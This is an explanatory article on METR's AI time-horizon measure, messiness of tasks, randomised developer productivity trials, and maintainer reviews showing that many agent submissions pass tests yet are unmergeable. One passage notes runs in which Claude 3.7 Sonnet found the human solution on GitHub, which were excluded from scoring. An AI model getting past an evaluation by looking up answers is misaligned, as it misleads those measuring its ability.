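# AI time horizons and real-world usefulness: messy tasks, mergeable code and METR's developer productivity trials

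## What the time horizon measures, and how METR tested it on messier tasks

METR, a research nonprofit, measures AI systems by the length of the software tasks they can complete. In March 2025 it reported that this length had been doubling about every seven months. Later that year, METR found in a randomised trial that experienced open-source developers took about 19% longer to complete tasks when they could use AI tools.

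Most of the evidence on this puzzle comes from open-source software, where anyone can read the code and propose changes to it. A project keeps its code in a repository, where people report bugs and request features as issues. To fix an issue, someone submits a pull request (PR), a proposed change to the code. A maintainer, one of the people responsible for the project, reviews the pull request and decides whether to merge it. The AI systems that do this work, called agents, are language models that run in a loop with tools such as a command line, which lets them carry out a task in many steps. SWE-bench Verified, a standard benchmark for agents, consists of 500 real issues from open-source Python projects. Its scoring is algorithmic, meaning that an automatic check (here a set of tests) decides whether the agent has succeeded. A maintainer might still decline to merge code that passes those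 tests.

### How METR calculates a horizon

An AI agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task that METR predicts it will complete half the time, where length is how long the task takes a skilled human. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the measure with 170 tasks from three collections. Software Atomic Actions (SWAA) supplied 66 single-step tasks that take a person one to 30 seconds, such as choosing which of four files is a shell script. HCAST supplied 97 software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks that take one minute to 30 hours. The other seven are open-ended machine learning research problems from RE-Bench that take eight hours each.

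METR timed the tasks by paying professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt them. Its own staff did the SWAA steps, which need much finer timing. There were more than 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, except for 21 HCAST tasks, whose lengths the researchers estimated. Only 286 of 558 attempts on HCAST and RE-Bench succeeded, and Kwa and colleagues suspect that leaving out the failures makes the longest tasks look shorter than they are.

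The agents then made about eight attempts at each task, with algorithmic scoring throughout. Where a task gave marks on a scale, METR set a threshold at roughly human performance and counted anything that reached it as a success. For each agent it then fitted a logistic curve, the S-shaped curve that statisticians use for yes-or-no outcomes:

p = σ(β(log₂ h − log₂ t))

Here p is the probability of success, t is the time the task takes a human, h is the agent's 50% horizon, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). The slope β sets how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the difference of logarithms is zero, so p is one half.

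Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 60 minutes and a slope of β = 0.6, a value chosen for illustration. A four-hour task is two doublings longer than the horizon, so the agent's chance of success is p = σ(−1.2), or about 23%. Its 80% horizon is the task length at which p = 0.8. This is 1.39/β, or 2.3, doublings shorter than an hour, which is about 12 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found a similar gap in real agents, whose 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons.

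The time horizon measures task difficulty, though people often take it for the time an agent can work unattended. Agents usually finish a task several times faster than a person would. Their chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean a 50% chance on every two-hour task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon is about two and a quarter hours. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

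### The trend since 2025

When METR first published its results, the leading model was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a horizon of about an hour. GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of about two seconds. Kwa and colleagues estimated that the horizon doubled every 207 days between 2019 and 2025, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days.

METR updated that figure in early 2026, when it moved to a larger suite of 228 tasks, which it calls Time Horizon 1.1. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizon barely changed, at 60 minutes, but those of the older GPT-4 models fell and GPT-5's rose. This made the trend steeper, with time horizons doubling every 131 days for models released since 2023 and every 89 days for models released since 2024.

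By then the suite had too few long tasks to measure the newest models precisely. Only 31 of the 228 tasks took eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gave the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR soon added a warning to its page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Estimates at this end of the scale also depend on the details of the curve-fitting. When METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake in March, recent models' horizons fell by up to 20%.

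In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published METR's newest measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new suite has much longer tasks and also includes some that call for judgment, on which the models did worse. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), citing The Information, reports that the current doubling time is about 3.6 months and that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis of the Time Horizon 1.1 data, found that four differently shaped curves fit the past data equally well but give very different forecasts.

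### Sixteen kinds of mess

The tasks used to produce these numbers are tidier than most work. They come with clear instructions and need little background knowledge, and a program scores the result. The environment rarely changes unless the agent changes it, and a single mistake rarely has serious consequences. Kwa and colleagues listed most of these differences and then tried to measure how much they matter.

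METR drew up 16 "messiness factors", features it expected to be more common in hard real work and to cause agents trouble. Two contractors and a researcher then recorded which factors each HCAST and RE-Bench task had. For example, a task is resource-limited if the agent can query a checker only a limited number of times and must use those queries wisely. It has a dynamic environment if relevant conditions change even when the agent does nothing. Other factors include a real chance of making an irreversible mistake early on, the need to coordinate several processes in real time, an opponent that exploits weak play, and having no easy way to check an answer before submitting it.

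A task's messiness score is the number of messiness factors it has, out of 16. The average score was 3.2, and no task scored above 8. METR estimates that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15, higher than any task in the suite.

Even within that narrow range, agents tended to do worse on messier tasks. Because longer tasks also tend to be messier, Kwa and colleagues calculated the success rate that length alone would predict and compared it with the agents' actual success rate. Each extra point of messiness was associated with a success rate roughly 8% lower, and messiness accounted for about a quarter of the variation in the gap between actual and predicted rates (R² = 0.25). The true effect may be smaller, since the researchers picked factors that they already believed would cause problems for models at the time.

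In one small experiment, making a task messier even helped the model. METR took a task that involves finding a fact in a folder of documents, scrambled the file names and removed the name of the report from the question. People needed 53 minutes instead of 24, but the success rate of OpenAI's o1 rose from 34% to 50%, apparently because the original question had led it to search for a name that did not quite match the one in the files. A simple count of messiness factors doesn't show when a change that makes a task harder for people can make it easier for a model.

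Agents did worse on the messier half of the tasks than on the cleaner half, but they improved at about the same pace on both. On tasks of under an hour, the success rate rose by 40 percentage points in both halves between January 2023 and May 2025, and METR found no sign of a plateau in the messier half. This is decent evidence that the trend is more than an artefact of the tidiest tasks. However, the suite has no tasks that would score 12 for messiness, so the result provides no evidence about those.

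### Two checks against real repositories

METR repeated the measurement on real software issues from SWE-bench Verified, using the benchmark's own estimates of human time. Annotators had sorted the issues by how long a fix would take an engineer who had spent a few hours getting to know the code: under 15 minutes, 15 minutes to an hour, one to four hours, or more than four. Kwa and colleagues used the geometric mean of each band's limits as the human time and fitted the same kind of curve for six models. The time horizon again grew exponentially, but it doubled about every 70 days, compared with every 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks.

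METR doubts that agents were improving twice as fast on real issues, as the results suggested. It asked people to fix four issues labelled as taking under 15 minutes, and they took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Two issues labelled as taking one to four hours took between two and three hours each, in line with their labels. If the easy issues take longer than their labels suggest, then weak models, which solve little else, get too short a horizon, and the trend from weak models to strong ones comes out too steep. The horizons are consistent with this explanation. Claude 3 Opus had a horizon of under a minute on SWE-bench Verified and of more than six minutes on METR's tasks, while the much stronger o1 had 51 minutes on the benchmark and 39 on METR's tasks. However, six issues are limited evidence for a correction. The benchmark's makers had also kept only issues that a program could check, so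 the replication provides little evidence about work that is hard to mark.

METR ran a test without that filter on one of its own repositories. It took five recent issues, split one in two, and gave the six tasks to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. Maintainers graded the results by hand, as they would a pull request, from 0 for a change that needed a fundamental rewrite to 1 for a change they could merge as it stood. The maintainers had also recorded how long they took to resolve the issues themselves, and outside contractors tried four of the six tasks.

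| Issue | Maintainer's time | Contractor's time | GPT-4o score | Claude 3.5 Sonnet score | o1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline step that fails on a missing folder | 5 min | 81 min | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.88 |
| Reweighting in a statistical resampling step | 20 min | 113 min | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One half of the split issue | 5 min | 69 min (slight variant) | 0 | 1.0 | 0.85 |
| Comments across ten Python files | 5 min | 93 min | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |

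The contractors took between five and 18 times as long as the maintainers, and the contractor who tried the resampling issue still scored only 0.25 on it. Either time could serve as the length of the task, but the agents' results fit the contractors' times far better. GPT-4o, for instance, had a horizon of about nine minutes on METR's tasks. With the illustrative slope of 0.6, the formula gives it a 63% chance on a five-minute task, and about 13% on tasks as long as the contractors found the same three issues to be. Its average score on those three was 0.12. (The scores include part marks, so the match is only a rough one.)

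The contractors often struggled because they did not know the tools. They had to find out what a particular data-pipeline program was or remind themselves how a statistical method worked. The agents had this knowledge but struggled with the wider context of the codebase. Adding the comments took a maintainer about five minutes, but the agents failed at it in all of their roughly 30 runs.

METR now describes a two-hour task as one that a new hire or a freelancer could do in two hours, and that someone who knows the project would finish sooner. On the ratios above, a one-hour horizon would correspond to between three and 12 minutes of a maintainer's time on familiar code. Four issues from a single repository are too few to establish that figure, but it seems hard to dispute that maintainers are faster. This matters for usefulness because the maintainer is often the one who decides whether to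 give a job to an agent, and also has to check the result. METR's maintainers took 3.5 minutes on average to grade a submission. They graded the easy issues faster, but a five-minute job left little time to save.

### Witkin's objection and Kwa's reply

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin criticizes METR's headline result using its own appendices. He points out that no model in METR's plot scored above 30% on the messier half of the tasks. METR says the messiness factors capture some of what separates its tasks from hard real work, so he thinks there is a strong case that the plot for the messier half should have been the main result.

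He has other complaints, mostly about how METR measured the time humans take. There were around three successful attempts per task. METR found the people largely through its staff's professional network and paid them by the hour, which rewards slowness. It also paid bonuses for speed, but he thinks these were too uncertain to help. By his count, about a third of the HCAST task families he could check have public solutions, which models may have seen in training. He concludes that one can learn almost nothing of substance from the benchmark.

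Thomas Kwa, the paper's first author, described its limitations in a note for METR in January 2026. He is answering critics in general and does not name Witkin, but he addresses many of the same points and concedes a good number of them. He writes that real tasks are messier and less well defined than METR's test tasks, and need more context. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at four hours and 49 minutes, and he has no idea whether the true figure is 3.5 hours or 6.5. He adds that people cannot necessarily delegate every task shorter than a model's time horizon, since some work is worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more.

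Kwa defends the slope of the trend. Task lengths span a factor of about 10,000, so even a large error in the human times should shift the line up or down without changing the doubling time much. He allows one exception, which his colleague Tom Cunningham raised. The times for most of the longer tasks are estimates, and a systematic error in them could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025.

Witkin anticipated this defence. He argues that the errors need not be uniform, since experts might shorten the long tasks far more than the short ones, which would make growth look slower. Agreement with other benchmarks doesn't persuade him either. Replying to readers of Transformer, which published his essay, he said that many of the human times in those benchmarks are also guesses and that AI companies tune their models for all these benchmarks. The mislabelled easy issues in SWE-bench Verified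 support his point about guesses.

Calculations so far support Kwa on the doubling time. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried the uncertainty in the human times through the whole analysis and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were less certain. A systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Accounting for failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, whereas Witkin would expect it to lower them. There was not enough data to test whether METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, which could change the doubling time.

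The 30% figure would also be a flawed headline. It is low partly because the messy tasks in the suite are mostly long. On the messier tasks of under an hour, agents' success rate rose 40 points, so it had reached at least 40% by May 2025. A success rate also depends heavily on which tasks the benchmark's makers included. But Witkin is right that the level of the time horizon is a poor guide to what an agent can do in an ordinary job, and Kwa does not really dispute this. For judging how useful agents are today, the level matters more than the growth rate, and METR's own results on messiness and context suggest a level well below the published one.

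The time horizon also assumes that the time a task takes a human is a sensible measure of its difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's 228 tasks and found that human time predicts difficulty for AI well over the whole range but hardly at all between two and 30 minutes. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore a much smaller step than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that the pattern will stay regular for tasks longer than a day.

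## Randomised trials of developers working with and without AI

A time horizon describes an AI agent working alone. In early 2025, developers who used AI mostly worked alongside it, writing prompts, checking the output and doing much of the coding themselves. Researchers can test whether this saves time by randomly deciding when a developer may use AI.

Several earlier trials had found that AI tools saved developers a lot of time. In one, freelancers built a simple web server with or without GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code as the developer types. Those with Copilot took 56% less time, and *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) notes that less experienced developers gained the most. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, doubt that such results carry over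 to ordinary work. The web server was a self-contained exercise with visible tests, and the model's training data probably included a lot of similar code.

Other studies did look at real work, but they counted output, such as lines of code or pull requests, and found increases of 14% to 51%. These counts can go up without anyone getting more done, since AI may write wordier code and developers may split one change into several pull requests. Researchers have not settled on a better measure. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (Wittig and Mailach, 2026) found 187 markers of productivity in the literature on AI coding assistants, and a typical study used only five of them.

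### How the early-2025 trial worked

METR timed developers on tasks the developers had defined in advance. It recruited 16 people who regularly contribute to large open-source projects, including the machine learning library scikit-learn and the main compiler for the programming language Haskell. They had an average of five years' experience with their project, and the projects averaged about 1.1 million lines of code. METR paid them $150 an hour. It decided against a bonus for each finished task, which might have led them to rush or split the work into smaller pieces.

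Each developer listed real issues, ideally of two hours or less, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. METR then used a simulated coin flip to allow or forbid generative AI on each issue. (It used a different method for 25 early issues, and excluding them barely changes the result.) When AI was allowed, the developer could use any AI tool, or none. Most chose Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in chat and agent, and ran it with Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose time horizon was about an hour.

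The developers recorded their screens and sent their changes through the project's usual review. They logged the time they actively spent working before and after that review. They completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without, averaging two hours each.

METR randomised tasks instead of developers, which suited such a small group. If it had split the developers into two groups of eight, differences in skill and between projects could easily have hidden the effect of AI. Instead, every developer worked under both conditions, so these differences largely cancelled out. The developers also defined their tasks before the random assignment, so nobody could look more productive by splitting a job in two afterwards.

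To estimate the effect, Becker and colleagues fitted a regression:

ln T = α + β·A + δ·ln F + ε

Here T is the logged time, A is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 otherwise, F is the developer's forecast of how long the task would take without AI, and ε covers everything else. The change in task time is e^β − 1, so a β of about 0.17 means that tasks take 19% longer. The regression includes the forecast to adjust for differences in task size. By chance, the tasks with AI were slightly bigger, with an average forecast of 116 minutes against 106. Comparing average times without this adjustment gives a 34% increase, whereas the regression gives 19%.

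### Expected, perceived and measured time

METR asked the developers for a forecast before the work and an estimate after it. It also asked 34 economists and 54 machine learning experts to predict the result.

| | Change in task time | A task that takes an hour without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% | 37 min |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | −38% | 37 min |
| Developers' forecast | −24% | 46 min |
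| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% | 48 min |
| Measured | +19% | 71 min |

The 95% interval for the measured effect runs from +2% to +39%, or from 61 to 83 minutes for the one-hour task. The interval gets somewhat wider when Becker and colleagues account for random variation in which developers took part. Because its lower end is close to zero, AI may have made no difference to these developers, though this is unlikely. The data are much less consistent with the 20% time saving the developers believed they had made.

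Although the developers misjudged how much AI would help overall, their forecasts were still informative in some ways. Forecast and actual times had a correlation of about 0.6, so the developers knew which tasks would be long. They also had some idea of where AI would help. On the tasks where they expected it to save the most time, a third or more, they were no slower with AI.

The screen recordings may help explain why developers didn't notice the slowdown. With AI, they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it prompting, waiting and reviewing. They were also idle slightly more often. Some found the work easier, and one "didn't really think about some of the problems" when using AI. After the study, 69% kept using Cursor. Work that takes less effort may feel quicker, and some developers may have been happy to work a little more slowly if it was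 easier.

### Why AI might have slowed them down

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations. They found evidence for five and against six, and reached no conclusion on the other ten. Many of their comparisons split an already small sample, and they warn against reading much into any single comparison.

The developers' over-optimism is one likely cause of the slowdown. They were free to ignore AI whenever it didn't help, so in principle it should never have slowed them down, but they kept using it because they thought it was making them faster.

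Another factor is how well the developers knew the code. AI slowed them down more on the kinds of task they had done often and on tasks they could do without looking anything up. It helped more with unfamiliar work. One developer who had never worked with Git hooks (scripts that run automatically when someone saves a change to a repository) thought the job would have taken three hours longer without AI. Another said that in a specialised part of the code he maintained, "there is no way agent mode can do better than me".

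The remaining three likely causes concern the AI's output. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions, and 56% of them said they often had to make major changes to the code they kept. Reviewing and cleaning up that code took about 9% of their time on tasks with AI. One developer spent at least an hour trying to solve an issue with AI before giving up and solving it himself. Developers also reported that the tools did worse in large, complicated codebases, where they sometimes put edits in the wrong place. The models also lacked knowledge that nobody had written down, such as why an odd-looking line was needed for older data. This fits METR's test on its own repository, where agents had knowledge of the tools but struggled with the codebase's context.

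The explanations that they considered unlikely are mostly possible flaws in the experiment:

| Possible explanation | Evidence against it |
|---|---|
| Cursor was an unfamiliar editor | Developers who used similar editors with and without AI still took 24% longer with it |
| Developers broke the rules or ignored the AI | AI use in only 3 of 54 labelled recordings of tasks without AI; no AI use in 16% of recordings where they could use it |
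| Developers dropped inconvenient tasks | Those who finished every assigned task took 21% longer with AI |
| Developers logged their time wrongly | +25% from the length of the recordings, against +24% from logged times on the same tasks |
| The result depends on the statistical method | Four other methods gave similar results |
| The models were out of date | Most developers used models that were among the best at the time |

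It's less clear whether more practice would have helped. Only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before, but they were slowed about as much as the rest, and there was no clear improvement over the first 50 hours of use. The only developer who reported more than 50 hours seemed to be roughly 25% faster with AI. After the paper came out, a second developer told METR that he had misreported his experience and had used Cursor for over 100 hours before the study. He had been slower with AI, and adding his tasks brings the estimated effect of AI for experienced users to about zero, though two people are too few to settle the question.

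Developers may also have done more on each task when they had AI. They wrote 47% more code relative to the forecast size of the task, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.16), and longer code isn't necessarily better. But those who said AI had led them to expand their tasks were slowed less than the others. Several said they had overused AI because they were in an experiment, yet those who said they had used it as normal also took longer with AI.

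Becker and colleagues don't claim that their developers or projects are typical, or that AI fails to speed up most programmers. Their findings are consistent with large time savings on small new projects or in unfamiliar code. They thought that better models, or better ways of using existing ones, might soon speed up these same developers. In early tests, agents got the core of some of these projects' issues right but left out tests and documentation. Most of the trial's tasks date from February and March 2025, so it provides little direct evidence about the tools of late 2026.

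### The trial that began in August 2025

METR started a new trial in August 2025, as agents such as Claude Code and Codex were spreading among open-source developers. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) published the results the following February in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* and explained why METR doesn't trust them.

The design was much the same, but the study was larger. Ten of the original developers returned and 47 new ones joined, some of them from smaller and less mature projects. Together they supplied data on more than 800 tasks in 143 repositories. METR now paid $50 an hour instead of $150.

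METR (2026) estimated that task time changed by −18% for the returning developers, with an interval from −38% to +9%, and by −4% for the new recruits, with an interval from −15% to +9%. At those estimates, a one-hour task would take the returning developers 49 minutes and the new recruits 58. Both intervals include zero, so neither result alone shows that AI saved time. The −18% may not be directly comparable with the earlier +19%, because the earlier figure covers all 16 original developers and the ten who returned may not have been typical of them.

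METR's main worry is a selection effect, a bias that arises when the people or tasks in a study differ systematically from those left out. More developers than before refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. One participant compared it to "trying to get across the city walking" after getting used to Uber. After the early-2025 trial, one developer had already said he was unlikely to join another such study for the same reason. The lower pay probably also deterred people, so it is hard to tell how many stayed away because of AI.

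Between 30% and 50% of the developers who did take part told METR that they had kept some tasks out of the trial because they didn't want to do them without AI. Some were also less likely to finish a task if they were randomly assigned to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If developers abandon the tasks that take longest without AI, the ones they complete make working without AI look faster than it is.

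The logged times also became less reliable, because developers who work on something else while an agent runs have no obvious way to divide up the time. If they count the whole wait, they overstate how much time they spent on the task with AI. METR doesn't know how large this error is, but considers it less serious than the bias from the selection of developers and tasks.

### How withheld tasks can distort the result

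An example with invented numbers shows how much selection could matter. Suppose a developer submits two tasks, each of which would take 60 minutes without AI. With AI they would take 50 and 55 minutes. METR's regression works with logarithms, so the natural average here is the geometric mean of the ratios of time with AI to time without it:

(50/60 × 55/60)^(1/2) ≈ 0.87

This is a change in task time of about −13%. Now suppose that the developer kept back a third task, which would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without. Including it gives

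(50/60 × 55/60 × 2/20)^(1/3) ≈ 0.42

or about −58%. All three tasks are made up, and −58% is not an estimate of what METR would have found. The last pair of numbers does echo a real remark, however. One participant admitted to avoiding issues that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand.

That remark was a guess about time saved, and the early-2025 trial showed how poor such guesses can be. But the developers in that trial were right that AI would do relatively better on some tasks than on others. If this still holds, the withheld tasks probably were better suited to AI than the submitted ones, and METR is right to think its figures understate the benefit. It is less clear by how much. METR thinks selection affected only a minority of developers and tasks, which would limit the bias, but the missing developers include the heaviest users of AI.

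### What METR concluded and tried next

Based on conversations with participants, METR thought it likely that AI was speeding developers up more in early 2026 than it had a year earlier. It called the trial "very weak evidence" of the size of the increase.

METR proposed several ways around the problem. Shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay might persuade people to work without AI for a while, but they would cost more per hour of data. Assigning people instead of tasks to work with or without AI would remove the temptation to withhold particular tasks, but it would put off even more of the keenest users, who would risk losing AI altogether, and would need more participants to detect the same effect. METR could also set everyone the same task, but this would lose the realism that had distinguished its trials from earlier ones. It also proposed studying records of AI use, improving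 its questionnaires and continuing to test agents on their own. In early 2026 METR surveyed 349 technical workers.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 2026) describes a pilot with a fixed task, in which participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a script for fine-tuning a model. METR randomly gave them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, or roughly 45% less time.

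Since everyone in the pilot had an AI model, nobody had a reason to refuse to take part or to hold back their best tasks. But the −45% compares two models, so it does not show whether using either one is faster or slower than working without AI. The task's result could also be measured with a clock, unlike a maintainer's judgment of a pull request.

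## Whether code that passes the tests could be merged

Algorithmic scoring usually checks only whether code passes the tests. In holistic scoring, a person judges the whole submission, including its tests, documentation and code quality, much as a maintainer would. METR's August 2025 *Research Update* compared the two methods on issues from two projects in METR's first developer trial.

### One function, scored both ways

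One of these issues came from stdlib-js, a very large library of JavaScript functions. It asked for a function that extracts part of a text by counting visible characters. JavaScript's built-in version counts units of storage, and a single emoji can take up several. For example, the emoji for a family of four consists of four emoji of people joined by invisible characters, so the built-in function can split it.

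The developer who originally resolved the issue wrote 26 tests. In one, the input is three emoji (a tulip, a slice of pizza and a pointing hand), and the function must return the second character, the pizza. Others cover Hindi and Chinese text, emoji with different skin tones, empty text, and positions counted back from the end. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, working as an agent, wrote a function that passed the tests without having seen them, which counts as a success under algorithmic scoring.

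METR's reviewer decided the submission was not ready to merge. The agent had not written adequate tests, its documentation fell short of the project's standards, and the code had formatting problems. The agent had also added needless checks on the inputs and written its own code to count the characters, although the library already had a function for that. None of this affects the text the function returns, so the 26 tests could not detect it. METR estimated that a person would need 15 minutes to fix the submission.

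### None of 15 submissions was mergeable

METR tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 issues, 15 from stdlib-js and three from Hypothesis, a Python library for testing software. The issues had taken the maintainers between 20 minutes and four hours each, with an average of 1.3 hours. Claude passed the tests 38% of the time, plus or minus 19 percentage points, excluding runs in which it found the human solution on GitHub.

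When success means passing the tests, these real issues were no harder for the agent than METR's benchmark tasks. With a horizon of one hour and the illustrative slope of 0.6, the formula predicts a 44% success rate on a 1.3-hour task. If an outsider would have taken five times as long as the maintainers, the prediction drops to about 17%, so the agent may have done better than its horizon would predict.

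METR staff then reviewed one submission for each of 15 issues. Four of the submissions had passed the tests, but none could be merged as it stood. With so few submissions, the true share that could be merged might be as high as about 20%.

| Problem | Submissions that passed the tests (4) | Submissions that failed the tests (11) |
|---|---|---|
| Core functionality missing or wrong | 25% | 100% |
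| Inadequate tests | 100% | 91% |
| Missing or substandard documentation | 75% | 89% |
| Formatting, linting or typing errors | 75% | 73% |
| Other code quality problems | 50% | 64% |

Every submission had at least three of these problems. Four submissions passed the tests, so 25% of that group is a single submission. In one of the four, the reviewer found a fault in the core functionality that the tests had missed. The other problems were about as common in code that passed as in code that failed, so passing the tests was little guide to the quality of the rest of the work.

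METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to make a passing submission mergeable, about a third of the time the maintainers took to do the whole job. The average across all 15 submissions was 42 minutes. The reviewers made these very rough estimates by comparing each submission with the human version.

Both projects have hundreds of contributors and strict rules about tests and documentation, so a small project might have accepted some of this code. METR used a basic agent and thinks better tools, or instructions written for each project, might have helped. Because the reviewers did not maintain either project, they may have misjudged what the maintainers would accept.

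### Four maintainers review 296 submissions

For its next study, published in March 2026, METR recruited four maintainers: two from scikit-learn, one from the documentation tool Sphinx and one from the testing tool pytest. They reviewed 296 AI submissions for 95 issues in SWE-bench Verified and decided whether they would merge each submission or request changes. The submissions came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. METR did not tell the maintainers whether a person or an AI had written each change, although they may sometimes have guessed.

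This study was less demanding than the one in August. The human fixes for these issues averaged about 17 lines of code, compared with more than 500 in the August study. METR also told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, because the agents hadn't been told to write proper ones. Inadequate tests had been the most common problem in August.

Maintainers don't always agree with one another, or with their project's past decisions. To measure this noise, METR had them review 47 human changes that the projects had really merged. They accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divides each model's merge rate by this figure:

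adjusted merge rate = raw merge rate / 0.68

If maintainers accepted 34% of a model's changes, its adjusted rate would be 50%, because they accepted its changes half as often as the human ones. Scores on the automatic tests don't need this adjustment, because all the human changes pass them.

On average, the models' test scores were 24.2 percentage points higher than their adjusted merge rates. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the submissions that pass the tests, even after allowing for noise.

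The correction is sensible but imprecise. The 68% comes from a sample of 47, so it has a margin of error of about 13 points either way, and a raw rate of 34% could correspond to an adjusted rate anywhere from 42% to 62%. METR's intervals don't include this uncertainty. The division also assumes that maintainers sometimes reject good changes but never accept bad ones. If they do both, the adjusted rates overstate the AI's performance. But a maintainer who recognised an old human change might have been more willing to accept it, which would make the AI look worse by comparison.

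The gap remained when METR tried a looser standard that allowed for unfinished details. This standard counted a submission as a success if the maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being mergeable. About 85% of the human changes met this standard, but the models' scores were still roughly half of their scores on the tests.

Maintainers rejected some changes for code quality, such as poor style or a failure to follow the project's conventions. They rejected others for functional faults the tests had missed, where the change broke other code or did not properly fix the issue. The mix of reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got many more changes accepted than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more functional faults in its passing code. Claude Opus 4 had fewer outright failures and more submissions whose only problem was quality, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly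 improved on quality. GPT-5 was substantially weaker on quality than the Claude models.

METR also turned both sets of results into time horizons:

| Model | Horizon according to the tests | Horizon according to maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 min | 2 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 min | 6 min |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 min | 4 min |
| GPT-5 | 39 min | 2 min |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 min | 8 min |

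The exact values are uncertain. The benchmark's issues span a narrow range of lengths, so some of these horizons come from extending the curve beyond the data. But for the newest model the difference is about sixfold, which is hard to explain by curve-fitting alone.

### Is the gap widening?

Test scores rose 9.6 percentage points a year faster than adjusted merge rates. If this continued, benchmarks would become steadily more misleading. METR calls the evidence for this trend weak, which seems right. The standard error is 5.5 points, which gives a 95% interval from about −1 to +20. When METR counted only models that were the best available at their release, which excludes GPT-5, the difference fell to 4.1 points a year with a standard error of 12.1. The gap also grew in Sphinx and pytest but apparently shrank in scikit-learn.

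Even if the gap between the share of changes that pass the tests and the share that maintainers would merge really were widening, code quality would not necessarily be falling behind. Suppose maintainers always accept half of the changes that pass the tests. A model that passes 40% of the time then has a gap of 20 percentage points, and a better model that passes 70% of the time has a gap of 35.

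Entropic Thoughts' blog post *Are LLMs not getting better?* draws a stronger conclusion from the same merge rates, that language models had not improved at programming for over a year. It compares three models of the rates by leaving out one data point at a time and predicting it from the rest. A flat line predicted best, with an average squared error of 0.0100, compared with 0.0117 for a single step up followed by a flat line and 0.0129 for a rising line.

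Results for five models can't support that. With so few points, a flat line has an advantage because it has no slope to get wrong. The flat line also fit better than the step, although METR reports a large rise in accepted changes between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A method that favors a flat line despite that rise could easily miss a smaller one. Still, METR's data don't clearly show merge rates improving during 2025 either, and the author acknowledged that nobody had yet measured newer models as carefully.

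METR does not claim that agents could not write mergeable code. Each agent had one attempt, whereas a human developer usually gets comments from a reviewer and revises the change. METR thinks better prompting could solve many of the problems with style and project standards. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from September 2025.

### Benchmarks that grade on quality

Later benchmarks have tried to measure quality directly. Senior SWE-Bench gives each model a basic solve rate and a "tasteful" solve rate, which also considers design preferences and a judge's rating of taste. *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench* (Ehrenberg, 2026) reports that in July GPT-5.5 had the highest basic rate, 56.8%, but a tasteful rate of only 15.9%. Claude Fable 5 fell less, from 46.5% to 29.1%, and ranked first on the tasteful measure. The gap therefore persisted in models much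 newer than those METR studied.

FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, grades code on whether a maintainer would merge it. In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) say that maintainers built the tasks from their own projects and spent more than 40 hours on each. The maintainers wrote the grading criteria in advance. Automatic tests check the criteria they can, and a language model judges others, such as readability. The agents also receive the project's rules on testing and style, which deals with one of METR's caveats.

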